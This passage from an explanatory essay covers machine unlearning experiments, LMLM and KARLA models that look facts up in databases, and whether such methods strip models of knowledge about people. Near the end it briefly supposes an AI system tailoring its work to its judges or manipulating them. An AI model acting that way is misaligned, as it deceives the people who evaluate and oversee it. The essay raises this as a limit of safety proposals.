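They then made every model unlearn biology with three methods. The first combined a weighted form of gradient ascent with training on the text to keep. The second trained on that text while pushing the weights away from their original values, and the third was RMU. They compared the damage when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the model's typical probability for the right next token had fallen by about a third.

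With gradient ascent and RMU, the model without any masking lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the most separated models did. With the second method, it lost 1.3 times as much, and the models' results overlapped within the margin of error. RMU did so little damage that the fourfold difference was small in absolute terms, and one lightly masked model did as well with RMU as the most separated ones.

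Even so, this is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement makes unlearning more harmful. The text and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, but the masking may have changed other properties of the models, as the researchers acknowledge, so the experiment can't isolate entanglement completely. The result is consistent with *RippleBench*, where the damage depended more on the method than on the model. The models in that study had all gone through ordinary training and may have been about equally entangled.

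The experiment separated biology from the rest of Wikipedia, rather than one person from another. The fields related to biology (medicine, chemistry and environmental science) are the closest counterpart to Velde's colleagues. Biology separated from these fields only about two thirds as much as from unrelated subjects. Separation still helped protect them under gradient ascent, again by a factor of about four, but the results with RMU showed no clear pattern. A model's knowledge of two engineers who worked for the same firm probably overlaps more than its knowledge of biology and chemistry. Separating the engineers could therefore be harder, but the experiment can't be used to estimate how much harder.

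### Keeping facts in a database

In the third approach, the model learns to look facts up instead of remembering them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained such models, abbreviated LMLMs, from scratch in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. A later version of the title replaces "Large" with "Limited".

They first had a language model go through about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and mark the facts in it as triples of entity, relation and value. This gave a database of 54.6 million triples, or roughly one for every 55 tokens, which is some indication of how much an encyclopedia would lose if someone filtered out all such facts. The same program inserted a lookup into the text wherever a fact occurred. A sentence about Napoleon's birth then has four parts:

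1. The opening words, "Napoleon was born on".
2. A query, which gives the entity (Napoleon) and the relation (birth date).
3. The value that the database returns, August 15, 1769.
4. The date again, as it stood in the original sentence.

The training loss is the usual one, except that it skips the third part:

L = −Σ log P(token t | all earlier tokens), over every t outside the returned values

(It also skips the marker that closes the lookup.) Training therefore does not reward the model for predicting the returned date. The model does have to predict the date in the fourth part, but it can copy that date from the lookup result. It has to learn when to write a query and what to request. In use, the model stops after writing a query, a program fetches the value, and the model continues.

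The LMLMs predicted unseen Wikipedia text better than ordinary models of the same size trained on the same articles, and matched them on five tests of language understanding and common sense. The table gives results for two tests of factual accuracy. FActScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports, and T-REx measures how well the model completes short factual statements.

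| Model | FActScore, ordinary | FActScore, LMLM | FActScore, LMLM without database | T-REx, ordinary | T-REx, LMLM | T-REx, LMLM without database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 10.7 | 20.6 | 14.9 | 41.2 | 54.6 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 type, 176M | 10.1 | 30.6 | 11.3 | 46.3 | 54.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 14.4 | 23.9 | 10.4 | 44.9 | 58.7 | 36.4 |
| Llama 2 type, 382M | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |

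With its database, the largest LMLM came close to Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many weights and scored 34.0 and 60.5. The columns without a database show that some knowledge stayed in the weights. Without it, the LMLMs still completed between 74 and 81 per cent as many T-REx statements as the ordinary models, and the two smallest did slightly better than the ordinary models on biographies. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an LMLM "does not memorize factual answers", which these figures don't support, but they concede elsewhere that some knowledge remains.

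Part of the remainder is probably guesswork, since a statement that begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" leaves a limited choice of professions. But the training method also lets some knowledge into the weights. If the annotating program misses a fact, the model learns it in the ordinary way. The loss also includes the queries, so the model can learn which questions suit which names. When asked for a biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, an LMLM with 176 million weights first looked up his playing position. It may have learned from the training queries that he was a player, or it may have guessed. The ordinary model of the same size described Ko Itakura as an ancient settlement.

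A database should help most with deletion. Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing the rows for 5 per cent of the invented authors in TOFU. A statistical test could no longer distinguish the model from one never trained on those authors. Removing the rows did not affect the model's other abilities, whereas NPO reduced them. For this test, however, they added lookups to an existing model, Llama 3.2 1B, and assumed that the database contained every fact in TOFU about the authors. Ordinary text about a real person would not be so completely annotated.

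Changing the database row for Velde's employer can't alter the row for her birthplace. No method of editing weights has managed to guarantee that kind of isolation. But changing one row doesn't update related facts. If the database also has a row for the city where she works, that row will list Rotterdam until somebody changes it.

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) taught pretrained models to look up facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on about 37,000 synthetic paragraphs containing queries to YAGO, a public database with 109 million facts. Like Zhao and colleagues, they excluded the returned values from the loss. On questions about obscure subjects, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 16 to 79 per cent.

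They also tested what happens when the database contradicts the model. For 400 entities, they replaced all the facts with those of another entity of the same kind, as if Paris had London's population and location. The version with 4 billion weights then gave the new answer 96.1 per cent of the time without further training. Placing the same facts in the prompt of an ordinary model worked 87.3 per cent of the time, and only 77.8 per cent for the most popular entities, where the model's own memory was presumably strongest. Because each entity received a complete set of new facts, the test does not measure whether changing one fact also updates the facts that depend on it. The researchers leave questions that need several lookups to future work.

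KARLA is much less suited to deletion. In a tenth of the training lookups, the database returned a failure signal, which taught the model to fall back on its own memory. With an empty database, the 8-billion-weight version answered 27.2 per cent of the questions correctly, almost the same as the original Qwen3's 27.3 per cent. Apparently, everything the original model knew was still in the weights. If a developer changed Velde's employer in the database, KARLA would probably give the new one, but if the developer deleted her row, KARLA could give the old employer again.

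### Knowing no individuals is not the same as having no model of people

A model could contain no biographies and still encode a great deal about people in general, such as that they grieve, bargain, lie to avoid embarrassment and write differently to a friend than to a court. Conversely, the knowledge base YAGO contains facts about vast numbers of people but no information about how any of them would react to bad news.

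Most of the methods here concern the first kind of knowledge. Masked training text still describes what PERSON1 did to PERSON2 and why PERSON2 was angry about it. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues deliberately kept pronouns, so a model trained on their masked text can still learn stereotypes about men and women. Masking removes the link to a particular name, including any clue in the name itself, such as the hint in Velde's surname that she speaks Dutch.

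The LMLM experiments include one direct comparison, on Social IQa, a test that asks about everyday social situations, such as why someone did something or how others will feel about it. The ordinary models scored 39.2 to 41.0 per cent and the LMLMs 39.9 to 40.8, so moving facts about individuals into a database had no visible effect on general knowledge of people. This is weak evidence, because guessing would score 33.3 per cent and models this small had little such knowledge to lose. A large model that kept a strong score on the same test after the change would be much more convincing.

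The distinction matters for proposals to build AI without human models, because a system can tailor its work to its judges, or manipulate them, without knowing anyone's name or birthplace. Masking names or moving biographies to a database would not prevent this.

Removable weights come closer in principle, since a developer could reserve a region for psychology as for virology. But virology is a small subject with its own vocabulary, and in the text used for the GRAM experiments, each hazardous subject made up at most about 1 per cent. Novels, court reports, product reviews and arguments about football all contain evidence of how people think and behave. If a developer labelled all of it for removal, the rest of the model would have little text left to learn from. Labelling only the psychology textbooks would mean relying on absorption to capture everything else.
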